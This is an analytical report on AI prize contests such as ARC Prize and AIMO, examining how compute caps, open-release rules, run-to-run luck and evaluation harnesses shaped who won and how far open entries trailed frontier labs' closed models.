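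Frieder's best entries scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. Nguyen and Trinh's best score was 56.67 with the same base model, on the same ARC-AGI-2 tasks and hardware, so the choice of base model can't explain the 30-point gap. In Frieder's ARC-AGI-2 system, several independent agents wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, then another agent inspected and revised their answers. One of the final entries also used a model trained further by trial and error on its own recorded attempts. Frieder attributes the result to the combination of these parts, not to any one of them.

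### Nitarach's experiments

At AIMO, Nitarach found almost the opposite, that nothing made a reliable difference once the base model was in place. The two findings are compatible, because Nitarach changed much less. The system ran gpt-oss-120b, whose parameters filled about 75 of the H100's 80 gigabytes. It made eight parallel attempts at each problem, and the model could write and run Python code in each. If four attempts agreed on an answer, the program stopped the others. It then took a vote, giving more weight to attempts in which the model had been more confident.

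Nitarach ran at least 23 experiments, most of which changed one thing at a time. Some replaced the model's prompt, and others changed the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token.

| Change | Score out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None (21 runs) | 39.3 on average; 34 to 42 |
| Three mixtures of four different prompts | 40, 40, 38 |
| Prompt to try small cases first | 37 |
| Prompt to work backwards | 39 |
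| Prompt to classify the problem first | 36 |
| Prompt to write code first | 41, 38, 34 |
| Prompt to write equations first | 39 |
| Lower temperature (two settings) | 38, 40 |
| Higher temperature | 37 |
| Equal mixture of prompts at a lower temperature | 36 |
| Three attempts instead of eight, longer prompt | 36 |
| Smaller model, eight attempts | 35, 28, 30 |
| Smaller model, three attempts | 26, 28, 31 |
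| Smaller model, 32 attempts | 26 |

Nitarach puts the effect of the prompts at about two points either way, though single results varied more. The prompt to write code first looked like an improvement when it scored 41, but two more runs brought its average down to 37.7. The unchanged system's scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, and Nitarach ran most variations only once, so the small differences in the table could all be luck. The paper's claim that performance fell steadily as the prompts became more varied is too strong, because the mixtures scored 40, 40 and 38, against an average of 39.3. It is also unclear why the submission log lists only 18 unchanged runs rather than 21, though those 18 have the same average.

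The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, averaged 31.0 with eight attempts, about 8 points below the larger one, a gap too big to be luck. When Nitarach raised the number of attempts to 32, the score fell to 26, probably because all 32 attempts shared one GPU and the same few minutes, so each had less time to reason. But this was a single run, and the three runs with eight attempts had varied by seven points. Two other models, one from NVIDIA with 120 billion parameters and one from Alibaba with 35 billion, each scored 23. The NVIDIA model had only three attempts per problem, so size alone doesn't determine the score either.

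Nitarach's experiments are decent evidence that these mixed prompts didn't help, but they don't explain why. Nitarach had expected mixed prompts to help because eight attempts by the same model might repeat the same mistakes. If the errors of N attempts have an average correlation of ρ, the vote counts as only N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent attempts, so at a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts would count as 2.6. Nitarach estimated the correlation from 19 sets of attempts, got a negative number every time, and concluded that varied prompts had nothing to correct. But the formula for the estimate always gives −1/(N − 1) when some attempts succeed and others fail, whatever the model's real correlation. This is −0.143 for eight attempts and −0.5 for three, exactly the values in the paper.

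Better selection might have helped more. According to an analysis by the contest's hosts, gpt-oss-120b found the right answer at least once in 20 attempts on about 45.5 of the 50 private problems, and on about 49 with 100 attempts. The 20-attempt figure is six problems more than Nitarach's average run solved. Some of the gap comes from fewer attempts, and some from problems where the model found the right answer but a wrong one got more votes. Nakago calls olympiad problems with numerical answers "easy to guess, hard to verify", since a program can't readily tell which answer is right.

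An ARC-AGI-3 entry that won a mid-year prize is similar. Its author added a lot to the gpt-oss-120b template, but ARC Prize reported that the top-scoring run had all of those additions switched off.

### Why luck matters

AIMO allowed one submission a day, and Nitarach used at least 18 submissions to re-enter the same program. Nitarach estimated that each run had a 5.6% chance of scoring 42 or more. Over 42 submissions, the chance of reaching that score at least once would be about 91%, even if the program never improved. Nitarach advised entrants to use their submissions for these "lottery tickets" instead of new prompts.

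The private leaderboard decides the prize, so a lucky public score isn't enough to win. But luck can still affect who wins when many people enter. Nakago gave an example where 200 people submit a program whose scores vary widely. About four of them reach 45, and a steadier program with a higher average has almost no chance of beating them all. For Nitarach's program, a score of 45 would be 3.4 standard deviations above the average, which should happen about once in 2,500 runs. The third contest's final ranking did differ greatly from the public one, and Nakago blamed a popular public program whose scores varied a lot.

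Entrants can create this variation on purpose. A program that gives up early on hard problems and accepts the first answer it finds will usually score lower, but in a lucky run it will save time and guess several hard answers correctly. The random order of the problems also adds luck, because a program may waste time on a problem it can't solve before it reaches an easy one. Nakago suggested that the organisers show all the problems at the start, or accept several answers with a stated confidence in each, but also saw drawbacks in more complicated scoring and new ways for entrants to extract hidden answers from the leaderboard.

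Sponsors could instead run each leading entry several times. Averaging four runs would halve the standard deviation of the score but require four times the computing. That may well be worthwhile when hundreds of thousands of dollars depend on a difference of one problem.

Luck seems to matter less in the ARC contest, where a program can see all the puzzles and plan its time. Nguyen and Trinh still found a standard deviation of 1.94 percentage points between runs of identical systems. Chance probably didn't decide first place in 2025, which was won by 7.5 points, but it could have decided the order of fourth and fifth, which were only 0.14 points apart.

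### Does a cap reward ideas over money?

If entrants can't raise their scores by using more hardware during scoring, better ideas should matter more. Several very small systems make this look plausible. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million parameters, less than a ten-thousandth as many as gpt-oss-120b. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes, and revises them in turn for up to 16 rounds. It scored 45% on the older ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer GPU, and it scored almost the same, 44% and 7%.

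A small model can still need a lot of compute to run. CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters and no prior training, and learns each puzzle separately from that puzzle's few examples. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that it took about 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer GPU. At that rate, 240 puzzles would need 80 GPU-hours, and the contest allows 48, though on different GPUs.

The cheapest system, AlexNot, has no neural network. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes how it searches for a short program that accounts for a puzzle's examples. It keeps a varied population of candidate programs, alters them, and favours those that describe the examples most compactly. Handwritten detectors for patterns such as movement and counting help the search. AlexNot solved 13.3% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 per task,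 over 5,000 times cheaper than the 2025 winner.

Case and Danger compare this with the top three contest scores of 2025, the third of which was 12.6%. However, those scores came from hidden puzzles, and anyone can study the public ones while designing a system. Case and Danger's combination of AlexNot and NVARC scored 31.5% on the contest leaderboard. Nguyen and Trinh's runs of NVARC alone averaged 29.0%, so AlexNot may have added 2.5 points, not much more than the usual variation between runs.

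None of these small systems came close to the top scores on its own. In 2025, NVARC's 24% was three times the Tiny Recursive Model's score, and by late 2026 the leading entries, including Frieder's, used large open-weight models and scored above 85%. The cap limited what entrants could spend during scoring, but the winning ideas were often ways to use the results of expensive earlier training within that limit. Outsiders also benefited from this, because they could download the base model for free, as Nitarach did.

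Entries also get no credit for using less computing than the cap allows. AlexNot finishes all 240 hidden puzzles on the contest machine in under five minutes of the 12 hours allowed, but this adds nothing to its score. A sponsor who wants efficient methods has to pay for them separately. ARC Prize partly did this in 2025 through its paper awards, which judges marked for qualities such as novelty and generality as well as accuracy. The Tiny Recursive Model won the first of these awards, worth $50,000, and NVARC received $25,000 for the highest score.

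## What must winners publish, and who stays away because of it?

ARC Prize and AIMO both pay only entrants who publish their work, but they differ in what entrants must publish and how soon.

ARC Prize requires entrants to release all the code and methods they wrote under a "permissive public domain license", such as CC0 or MIT-0. An entrant who applies CC0 gives up the copyright, so anyone may copy, change or sell the code without giving credit. MIT-0 has nearly the same effect. CC0 doesn't cover patents, so an entrant could in principle publish a method and still hold a patent on it.

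Entrants can't give away rights in other people's work, so ARC Prize has a looser rule for borrowed code. That code needs only an open-source licence that allows public sharing, such as Apache-2.0 or GPLv3. These licences come with conditions, such as GPLv3's requirement that anyone who distributes a modified version release its source code on the same terms.

AIMO Prize required winners of its first contest to publish their code, methodology, data and model parameters. ARC Prize doesn't list data or parameters separately, but it requires entries to be reproducible, which would be hard without the model. The rules probably differ more on training data. Numina, which won under the AIMO rule, released its datasets as well as its models, whereas a team could arguably satisfy ARC Prize with a working program and a description of how it made its data.

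### Why the timing matters

In 2024, ARC entrants could see their scores before deciding whether to publish. Entries closed on 10 November, and teams had until 24 November to release their solutions (ARC Prize, *2024 Code Submissions Closed*, 2024). The *ARC Prize 2025* rules required entrants to publish before they received their official score on the private tasks, and the 2026 contest kept that rule.

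In 2025, the top score earned $25,000 and the second $10,000. Suppose a team would lose an advantage worth $15,000 by publishing. If it already knows its rank, it will publish if it came first and keep its work secret if it came second. If it must decide in advance, and thinks first and second place equally likely, its expected prize of $17,500 exceeds the loss, so it will agree to publish and the sponsor will get the method even if the team comes second.

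The rule can also prevent the sponsor from getting a winner's method. If the same team gave itself only a one-in-five chance of first place and otherwise expected to come second, its expected prize would be $13,000, so it would keep its work secret even if it had the best entry. In practice, the running leaderboard shows entrants roughly where they stand when they decide.

The rule may have a stronger effect on publicity. A team that refuses to publish now gets no official score, so it can't say it came first on the private tasks. In 2024, a team could get public credit for the best score without releasing its code.

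The earlier deadline doesn't seem to have put off many outsiders. ARC Prize had 1,430 teams in 2024 and 1,455 in 2025, and paper submissions rose from 47 to 90. The comparison is rough because ARC Prize also introduced harder puzzles and doubled the computing allowance in 2025. The total is also weak evidence about the few funded teams with valuable methods to protect.

### MindsAI

MindsAI, the team that kept its code private in 2024, consisted of Jack Cole, Mohamed Osman and Michael Hodel. An early version of its system had won the 2023 ARCathon, a forerunner of ARC Prize. About six weeks into the 2024 contest, MindsAI became the first team to score above 40%, according to ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 3*.

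ARC Prize (2024) reports a final score of 55.5% for MindsAI and 53.5% for a team called the ARChitects, a gap of about two puzzles on the 100-puzzle private set. MindsAI didn't publish its solution, and the ARChitects took the $25,000 first prize. The foundation had said it would include only open-source entries on the final leaderboard, but it still reported MindsAI's score in a note below the winners.

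*Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025) reports a higher score of 58% for the final version of the system on the private set. Either score would have put MindsAI first.

ARC Prize said its incentives for open-sourcing were "not quite compatible" with well-funded startups, and cited MindsAI as evidence. By June 2025, MindsAI was the core research team at Tufa Labs, which ARC Prize (2025) named as one of at least eight organisations with more than $1 million in funding that had worked on the puzzles in 2024. This is the sponsor's explanation, and MindsAI may have had other reasons for not open-sourcing its work.

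The grand prize may be one reason MindsAI did not publish. No one reached 85% in 2024, so the $600,000 for that score remained available for a later contest. Publishing would have earned MindsAI $25,000 but given its rivals the leading method. If that reduced the team's chance of later winning the $600,000 by more than about four percentage points, its expected winnings were higher if it kept the method secret. This reason would apply even to a team with no investors. It no longer applied to the ARC-AGI-2 track in 2026, because ARC Prize announced that this was the track's last year and that the top score would win the grand prize.

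MindsAI kept its working system secret, but its main idea was already public. The newsletter directed readers to a podcast interview about the team's approach, and *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the organisers' technical report, outlined the method. The method, test-time training, retrains the model on each hidden puzzle. It was already a dominant approach among entries that used language models, and NVARC used it a year later.

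Cole and Osman published a detailed account in June 2025, seven months after the contest closed. To train on a new puzzle, a step called test-time training, their program holds back one of the worked examples and treats it as a practice question with a known answer. It makes more practice questions by swapping colours, rotating or flipping the grids, and changing the order of the examples. To answer the real puzzle, it solves several altered copies, undoes the changes and chooses an answer by vote. They reported that voting multiplied the system's accuracy by 2.6 and that test-time training then tripled it.

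These details would have helped other teams more if MindsAI had published them in November 2024. The next contest had already been running for over two months when the paper appeared.

MindsAI entered again in 2025, published its code, and won $5,000 for third place. In 2026, Tufa Labs released its ARC-AGI-3 entry in the middle of the contest. So funded companies will sometimes accept an open-release rule. It's hard to tell whether the earlier deadline changed MindsAI's decision, because the team also had less to protect by then. The puzzles were new, and it was well behind the leader.

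### Why frontier labs stay out

The internet ban and the open-release rule together exclude closed models. The ban keeps people outside the labs from using GPT or Claude. A lab could upload its own model to Kaggle if it could make the model fit on the machine, but it would have to publish the model to collect a prize. AIMO's rule explicitly covers model parameters, and ARC's rule on code and methods probably covers them too if the entrant built the model.

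Even AIMO's $5 million grand prize can't make up for what a lab like OpenAI or Anthropic would lose by publishing its best model. Both companies earn billions of dollars a year, mostly by selling access to models whose parameters they keep secret. If either published those parameters, rivals could study the model and customers could run it without paying.

A lab could enter a model it has already released, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and publish only its new code and training methods. But it would be competing with a weaker model than the ones it sells, and thousands of other teams could download the same model. Its training methods might also help its commercial rivals. NVIDIA risks less by publishing because it mainly sells chips, and it benefits when more people run open models on them.

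Labs seem to be interested in the problems even when they stay out of the contests. In December 2024, ARC Prize said several large corporate labs had started working on its puzzles internally.

Other organisers admit closed models by not requiring winners to release them. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), a contest for school students, also has a track for AI models. Its 2026 rules allowed each organisation to enter up to three models, one of which could be internal and unavailable to the public (IOAI, 2026). Open and closed models shared one leaderboard. The first entry was free, or the first two for sponsors, and each additional model cost €25,000. Such a contest can compare the strongest systems, but researchers may learn very little about how the best one works.

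### The unpaid leaderboard

ARC Prize gives labs a place to compete without publishing. In 2024 it ran a second leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub, which paid no prizes but allowed internet access and about 1,000 times the contest's computing budget. Testing a commercial model means sending the puzzles to the company's servers, where they could leak. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) explained that the organization therefore used 100 semi-private puzzles for the leaderboard and kept the fully private set for the contest.

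The current version gives a lab an independently checked score and lets it keep its model secret. Labs seem to value this. By December 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all reported ARC scores in the documents released with their new models, according to ARC Prize (2025). A year earlier, OpenAI invited ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt to join its livestream announcing the o3 model.

OpenAI has also publicly disputed a low score, though no prize money depended on it. After GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, the company argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official test setup had held the model back. The two settings let the model keep its earlier reasoning and compress its record of what had happened.

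ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* put the cost of one of these tests, in September 2026, at $26,000, slightly more than the prize for the highest score in the 2025 contest.

The unpaid leaderboard weakens the open-release rule a little, since a lab can get publicity from it without publishing anything. But if ARC Prize closed the leaderboard, labs would probably still stay out of the contest and would report scores that nobody had checked. The sponsor therefore seems to lose few entrants by keeping the leaderboard.

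The leaderboard also suits outsiders who want to work with commercial models. In 2025, ARC Prize added a category for "model refinements", software that improves an existing model's answers. Poetiq released its refinement software, although the Gemini model it ran on remained closed. The top two teams on the unpaid leaderboard in 2024 also released their code. Some outsiders evidently publish without being paid to, so a sponsor can't assume that its prize money produced every open solution.

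### How far down must openness go?

An entrant can comply with ARC's open-release rule and still depend on a model that nobody outside a large company could recreate. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under Apache-2.0, one of the licences that ARC Prize accepts for borrowed code. Anyone may share the model, but OpenAI hasn't published its training data or code, so a winner who builds on it can explain only the work done after its release.

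Most leading entries depend on models like this. Partway through the 2026 contest, ARC Prize gave its first "milestone" awards for ARC-AGI-3 to the best open solutions. Tufa Labs came first with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba. The second- and third-placed entrants both used Google's Gemma-4-31B, in programs adapted from ARC Prize's template for gpt-oss-120b.

Tufa Labs reported that its gains came from better base models and from reading images as well as text. Tools the team wrote by hand made the results worse. An outsider's score may therefore depend on what Alibaba, Google or OpenAI has released before the deadline. These companies also decide the model's size and could keep the next one closed.

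Outsiders already relied on companies' models in 2024, when Guillermo Barbadillo took second place with a Qwen model of half a billion parameters. Barbadillo trained it on several kinds of puzzle-related tasks, and then again on each new puzzle. The base model now seems to contribute more to an entry's score. Nitarach's AIMO entry got most of its score from gpt-oss-120b without any further training.

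AIMO Prize (2026) went further in its June 2026 contest by admitting only fully open base models. The three permitted families were OLMo from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, SmolLM from the company Hugging Face, and Apertus from Swiss public research institutions. All three developers publish their training data, so anyone can check it for contest problems or similar ones. Researchers can also investigate which data gave a model a particular ability.

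Entrants who use open models give up a lot of ability. *Frontier AI Systems Solve up to 9/10 Problems*, an October announcement by First Proof (2026), which tests AI on research mathematics, reports that the best closed system solved nine of ten problems. An open-weight system that used Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved none. It was the only open-weight entrant, so the software around the model may also have been at fault. Fully open models are usually even weaker than the best open-weight ones.

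Requiring a fully open base model is probably too strict for a sponsor that wants the best mathematical solver the public can download. It makes more sense for a sponsor that wants to learn which methods work. Lower scores matter less to that sponsor, because every entrant must start from a weak model and the organisers can examine where each entry's ability came from. AIMO can pursue both aims because it runs separate contests.

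### Building on winners and copying them

ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop argues that researchers progress faster when they can build on one another's work, and contrasts this with the major labs' growing secrecy, according to Sequoia Capital's *Zapier’s Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI*.

In the ARC contests, teams have built on earlier published work. After the ARChitects published their 2024 winning system, NVIDIA's NVARC team improved it, added parts based on the Tiny Recursive Model, and won in 2025. The Tiny Recursive Model grew out of an earlier published design, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Nguyen and Trinh used NVARC's model as one starting point for their 2026 work, and Case and Danger combined it with their own system, which they also released under CC0.

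It is harder to know how much of this work would have stayed secret without the rule. ARC Prize reported that all its winning solutions in 2024 and 2025 were open source, but the rule required them to be. University researchers usually want to publish anyway. The rule matters more for companies, and in 2024 the highest-scoring team still chose not to publish its solution.

Teams that publish their work may also gain less from it than their rivals do. The ARChitects returned in 2025 with a new design and finished second to NVIDIA's NVARC team, which had improved the ARChitects' earlier design. Because that design was under a public-domain licence, NVIDIA did not have to pay or credit them.

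Labs can use outsiders' work in the same way without publishing any of their own. ARC Prize expects improvements such as Poetiq's to eventually become part of commercial AI systems. Requiring GPLv3 instead of CC0 wouldn't do much to stop this, because GPLv3 requires people to share source code only when they distribute a program. A lab that runs the program on its own servers and sells only the answers doesn't distribute it.

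Sponsors also have to consider copying during a contest, most of which comes from templates the organisers provide and programs entrants choose to share. The main open-release rule causes little of it, since entrants can wait until submissions close before publishing. About six weeks into the 2024 ARC contest, only six teams had beaten the open-source templates. A template lets a newcomer start quickly, but it also gives entrants a reason to wait for someone else's improvement, make a small change and submit the result.

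ARC Prize created milestone awards to encourage people to try new ideas and share them earlier. It paid $37,500 for the best open solutions to ARC-AGI-3 as of 30 June 2026 and set a second milestone for 30 September, before the contest ended on 2 November. After the first awards, ARC Prize encouraged newcomers to copy a winning entry and improve it.

A leading team has to weigh the milestone award for publishing early against the help that publishing gives its rivals. If the final prize were $100,000 and the milestone award $20,000, publishing early would be worthwhile if it reduced the team's chance of winning the final prize by less than 20 percentage points. Tufa Labs published partway through the contest and still won the ARC-AGI-3 track in the ARC Prize results that December, but one case can't show how risky early publication usually is.

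Entries that build on shared work can end up very similar. At the first milestone, the second- and third-placed entries used the same template and base model, and both chose moves by showing the model images of the game. The third entry's best run used none of its author's additions, so ARC Prize in effect paid two entrants for much the same system.

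## Who has won under these rules, and how far behind the labs were they?

No frontier lab has won the main contest of either ARC Prize or AIMO. Outsiders have won at least four times and NVIDIA twice.

| Contest | Winner | Class of entrant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMO 1, 2024 | Numina | Outsider | 29/50 |
| ARC Prize 2024 | The ARChitects | Outsider | 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 |
| AIMO 2, 2025 | NemoSkills | Other large firm (NVIDIA) | 34/50 |
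| ARC Prize 2025 | NVARC | Other large firm (NVIDIA) | 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| AIMO 3, 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | 46/50 (top leaderboard score) |
| ARC Prize 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen | Outsider | 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| ARC Prize 2026 | Tufa Labs | Outsider | 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 |

Scores from different years can't be compared directly, because AIMO's problems got harder with each contest and ARC Prize moved to harder puzzles in 2025. ARC Prize's fall from 53.5% to 24.03% therefore doesn't mean that entrants got worse.

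The winner of the third AIMO contest is uncertain. Nitarach gives 46 as the top leaderboard score, but the private ranking, which decides the prizes, differed greatly from the public one. *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026), an event page from Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII), credits Shuhei Kobayakawa with the third-best solution but doesn't name the team that came first. Nitarach, a lone entrant who spent nothing on training, scored 42 in their best run, four problems short of the top score.

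NVIDIA's two winning teams shared a member, Ivan Sorokin. He was on the AIMO team, and NVIDIA named him and Jean-Francois Puget as the members of NVARC. NVIDIA said it directed its AIMO prize money to a foundation that supports charities, so the money was probably a minor reason for entering. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* doesn't say whether NVIDIA competed in 2026, so the outsiders who won that year may not have faced the firm.

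Chen is at Waseda University in Tokyo and had already won two of AIMO's side prizes, according to NII. Faisal put Chen's winnings from the 2026 ARC contest, including awards for papers, at about $450,000, nearly half of everything ARC Prize paid out that year. Tufa Labs came second on ARC-AGI-2, and Chen's team came second on ARC-AGI-3.

That team entered under the name Fields Model. The Fields Model Initiative supplies GPUs to researchers in its interpretability contest, and NII listed Chen as a speaker at a Fields Model event in July. Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) says where the team got its training compute. If the initiative supplied it, Chen's win supports giving outsiders compute at least as much as it supports capping the compute they use during scoring.

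The table may also understate what capped systems could do, because it leaves out teams that didn't collect a prize. One of them, MindsAI, had the highest score in 2024. An undated *ARC Prize 2025* leaderboard showed the company Giotto.ai first with 27.08%, above NVARC's eventual winning score, yet Giotto.ai isn't among the five teams on ARC Prize's final list. It may have declined to publish, or done badly on the private puzzles. Guillermo Barbadillo's score fell from 11.94% on the earlier leaderboard to 6.5% on the final list, but Giotto.ai's would have had to fall by about 20 points to miss the top five on score alone.

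### Was it the hardware or the ban on closed models?

Entries in these contests must run on a small machine and can't use closed models, which puts them at a disadvantage to a lab's best system. In 2025, AIMO and OpenAI ran an experiment that partly separates the effects of these two limits. AIMO published the results that September as *The gap between commercial and open-source LLMs for Olympiad-level math is shrinking*.

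The experiment used 50 problems from the second AIMO contest. AIMO reran the top two Kaggle entries, which had scored 33 and 34 on the contest's four L4 GPUs, on eight H100s. OpenAI's o3-preview, an early version of a reasoning model not yet on sale, attempted the same problems.

| System | Hardware | Score out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Top two contest entries | Four L4s | 33 and 34 |
| The same entries | Eight H100s | 35 |
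| o3-preview | Undisclosed | 43 to 47 |

Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, compared with 96 for four L4s, and each H100 is many times faster than an L4. The extra hardware raised scores by only one or two problems. Nitarach's scores for an unchanged program had a standard deviation of 1.7 problems, so a gain that small could be luck. o3-preview still led the improved entries by eight to twelve problems, which is much harder to explain by luck.

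The better machine closed between 8% and 20% of the gap, depending on which entry and which o3-preview score we compare. On these figures, excluding closed models lowered scores far more than limiting the hardware did. Nitarach says commercial models solve all 50 problems in this evaluation with enough compute. That probably reflects more generous scoring than one answer per problem, but it would make the gap even larger.

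But a serious weakness of the experiment is that the open entries kept the models their teams had chosen for four L4s. NemoSkills had trained a 14-billion-parameter model because a much larger one wouldn't have been practical on that machine. A team preparing for eight H100s could have used something like DeepSeek-R1, the model whose solutions NemoSkills trained on. At four bits per parameter, its 671 billion parameters would take up about 336 gigabytes, little more than half the available memory. The experiment therefore measured how much small models gain from more powerful hardware, and some of the remaining gap may be due to the hardware cap.

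OpenAI didn't disclose what hardware o3-preview used. If it needed much more than eight H100s, part of its lead came from evaluation compute that no plausible contest would have provided. Ordinary entrants couldn't have used o3-preview before the deadline even if the rules had allowed closed models, because it wasn't on sale.

A cleaner test would have given the Kaggle teams a few months to prepare for the larger machine. That test wasn't run, but the third AIMO contest offers some indirect evidence. It replaced the four L4s with a single H100, which is faster but has slightly less memory. Nitarach averaged 39.3 on that machine with gpt-oss-120b, five problems more than NemoSkills had solved on an easier set. The main change between the two contests was that OpenAI had released gpt-oss-120b for anyone to download. So the ban on closed models probably did lower scores more than the hardware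 limit in early 2025, but the size of its effect depends on how far the best downloadable models trail the closed ones, which can change within months.

### ARC-AGI-2, a year apart

On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, entrants and labs have both posted scores in two successive years, so we can follow the gap over time.

| | Winning contest entry | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 24% at $0.20 per task | Gemini 3 Pro: 31% at $0.81 per task; with Poetiq's software, 54% at $31 |
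| Late 2026 | 91.25% at about $0.20 per task | Claude Fable 5.2: 93.8%; Gemini 4 Carbon: 94.2%; GPT-6.2: 95.8% |

The 2026 cost for the contest entry is an estimate that assumes the same compute cap as in 2025. The closed models' 2026 scores come from ARC Prize's results list, which doesn't give prices.

The gap between the contest winner and the best closed system shrank from 30 percentage points to less than 5. When NVIDIA won in 2025, it said its 4-billion-parameter model had beaten far larger and more expensive ones. That was true of many models, but not of Gemini 3 Pro. By 2026, the winner had nearly matched the labs' best systems.

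The narrowing of the gap looks less impressive if we count failures. In 2025 the contest winner failed on 76% of puzzles and the best closed system on 46%, a ratio of 1.7. In 2026 the figures were 8.75% and 4.2%, a ratio of 2.1. The difference between any two good systems has to shrink as scores approach 100%, so part of the apparent catching up is because few puzzles were still hard for either system. Contestants were also tested on the private hidden set and labs on the semi-private one, which could account for a difference of a few points.

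Measured in time, Chen's entry was four or five months behind the labs. ARC Prize lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% on 9 June 2026 and GPT-5.6 at 92.5% on 9 July. Chen's score was between those two when the contest closed in early November.

Entrants closed the gap with software and further training aimed at these puzzles, not just by downloading better models. The contest's leading teams scored above 85% this way, while the best DeepSeek model on ARC Prize's list scored 78.1%. Ideas also helped small models. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, well above the score of the previous year's winner, whose model was about 50 times as large.

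This specialisation makes the result a poor guide to general ability. Contest teams spent months on one kind of puzzle, while the labs' scores come from general-purpose models that also write software and answer medical questions. A capped open system would probably trail by much more on a task its builders hadn't prepared for. First Proof's test on research mathematics is consistent with this, but it had only one open-weight entrant, too few to be conclusive.

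### ARC-AGI-3 and the choice of harness

The gap on ARC-AGI-3 depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The harness controls what the model sees at each turn, what information it keeps from earlier turns and how its choices become moves. Memory matters more here than on ARC-AGI-2 because a player has to discover the rules by acting, and has to rediscover them if it forgets what happened on earlier moves.

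ARC Prize tests closed models in two ways. Its standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward any notes it selects, as ARC Prize explained in September 2026. A provider adapter uses features of the company's own service, so the model can also keep its internal reasoning from one move to the next.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
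| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

On the standard harness, Faisal's scores for the three models span 31 points, with Claude Fable 5.2 first. With provider adapters, all three are within 3 points and GPT-6.2 Astra leads. Much of the difference between companies on the standard harness therefore comes from how much losing its reasoning lowers each model's score.

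ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number taken by people seeing the game for the first time. A system scores 100% if it completes every level of every game at least as efficiently as that human baseline. A system that finishes a game through long trial and error loses most of the credit.

Outside researchers found an even larger effect in July 2026. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema that makes a model write the game's rules as a working program. The harness checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far, has the model correct any mistakes, and then plans moves inside the program. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games with the official setup and 95.35% with Schema. A combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 reached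 99%.

Those figures are somewhat generous because anyone can study the public games, and because Zeng and colleagues reran any game on which the system scored below 80, using a stronger model or setting, and kept the better result. Rerunning only the low-scoring games this way raises the average even if nothing else improves, but it can't plausibly explain a rise of 82 points. OpenAI had seen a similar gain on a smaller scale. In one game where no frontier model had solved any level beyond the first under the official setup, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and compress its history.

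Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. That was about 2 points above GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness, about 9 below Claude Fable 5.2, and 27 below the best adapter score. The adapter scores are the fairer comparison, because contest entrants design their own harnesses and memory is one of the main things they work on. It makes little sense to compare such systems with a closed model whose harness discards its reasoning. Frieder's agents, for example, kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, which they could consult after the model's working memory had filled up.

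The standard scores are still useful for comparing models on equal terms, but they don't measure what contestants lost by being unable to use closed models. The relevant figure for that is the score a good team could achieve with a closed model and its own harness, which is close to 100%.

ARC Prize reported that a standard run of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, cost $26,000 and scored 62.7%. The outsider's system scored higher within the contest limit of nine hours on one RTX PRO 6000. If such a chip rents for about $2 an hour, the whole run cost about $18, less than a thousandth as much. The two runs may not have covered the same number of games, but no plausible correction would make their costs similar. A user who cares about the price per game might reasonably prefer the outsider's system to the lab's.

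### What the number of entrants can tell us

ARC Prize had 1,455 teams in 2025 and 8,466 in 2026. The 2026 figure combines two Kaggle contests, and a team that entered both is probably counted twice. Each 2026 contest averaged about 4,200 teams, nearly three times the 2025 figure. Entries per team rose slightly, from 10.4 to 11.6, and the number of papers rose from 90 to 708.

AIMO grew at a similar pace, from 1,161 teams in the first contest to more than 4,000 in the third. PR Newswire reports that 16,104 people registered for the first contest, but only 1,401 took part. For 392 of them (28%), it was their first Kaggle competition, and 32 of these newcomers finished in the top 100. Experience on Kaggle therefore can't have been a great advantage, though some of the newcomers may have been experienced AI researchers.

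These numbers are good evidence that almost anyone can submit an entry, but poor evidence about why more people did. ARC Prize paid out far more money in 2026 than in 2025, and AI coding tools improved enough in between that one person could build in a weekend what used to take a team. Neither organiser has run a similar contest without a compute cap, so we can't tell how many people the cap attracts.

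Even in a large field, few entrants may have a realistic chance of winning. Of the thousands of teams in 2026, four passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, and the same two teams took first and second place in both tracks. The ARChitects, Barbadillo and MindsAI all had top-five scores in both 2024 and 2025, and MindsAI had become part of Tufa Labs before Tufa Labs won in 2026.

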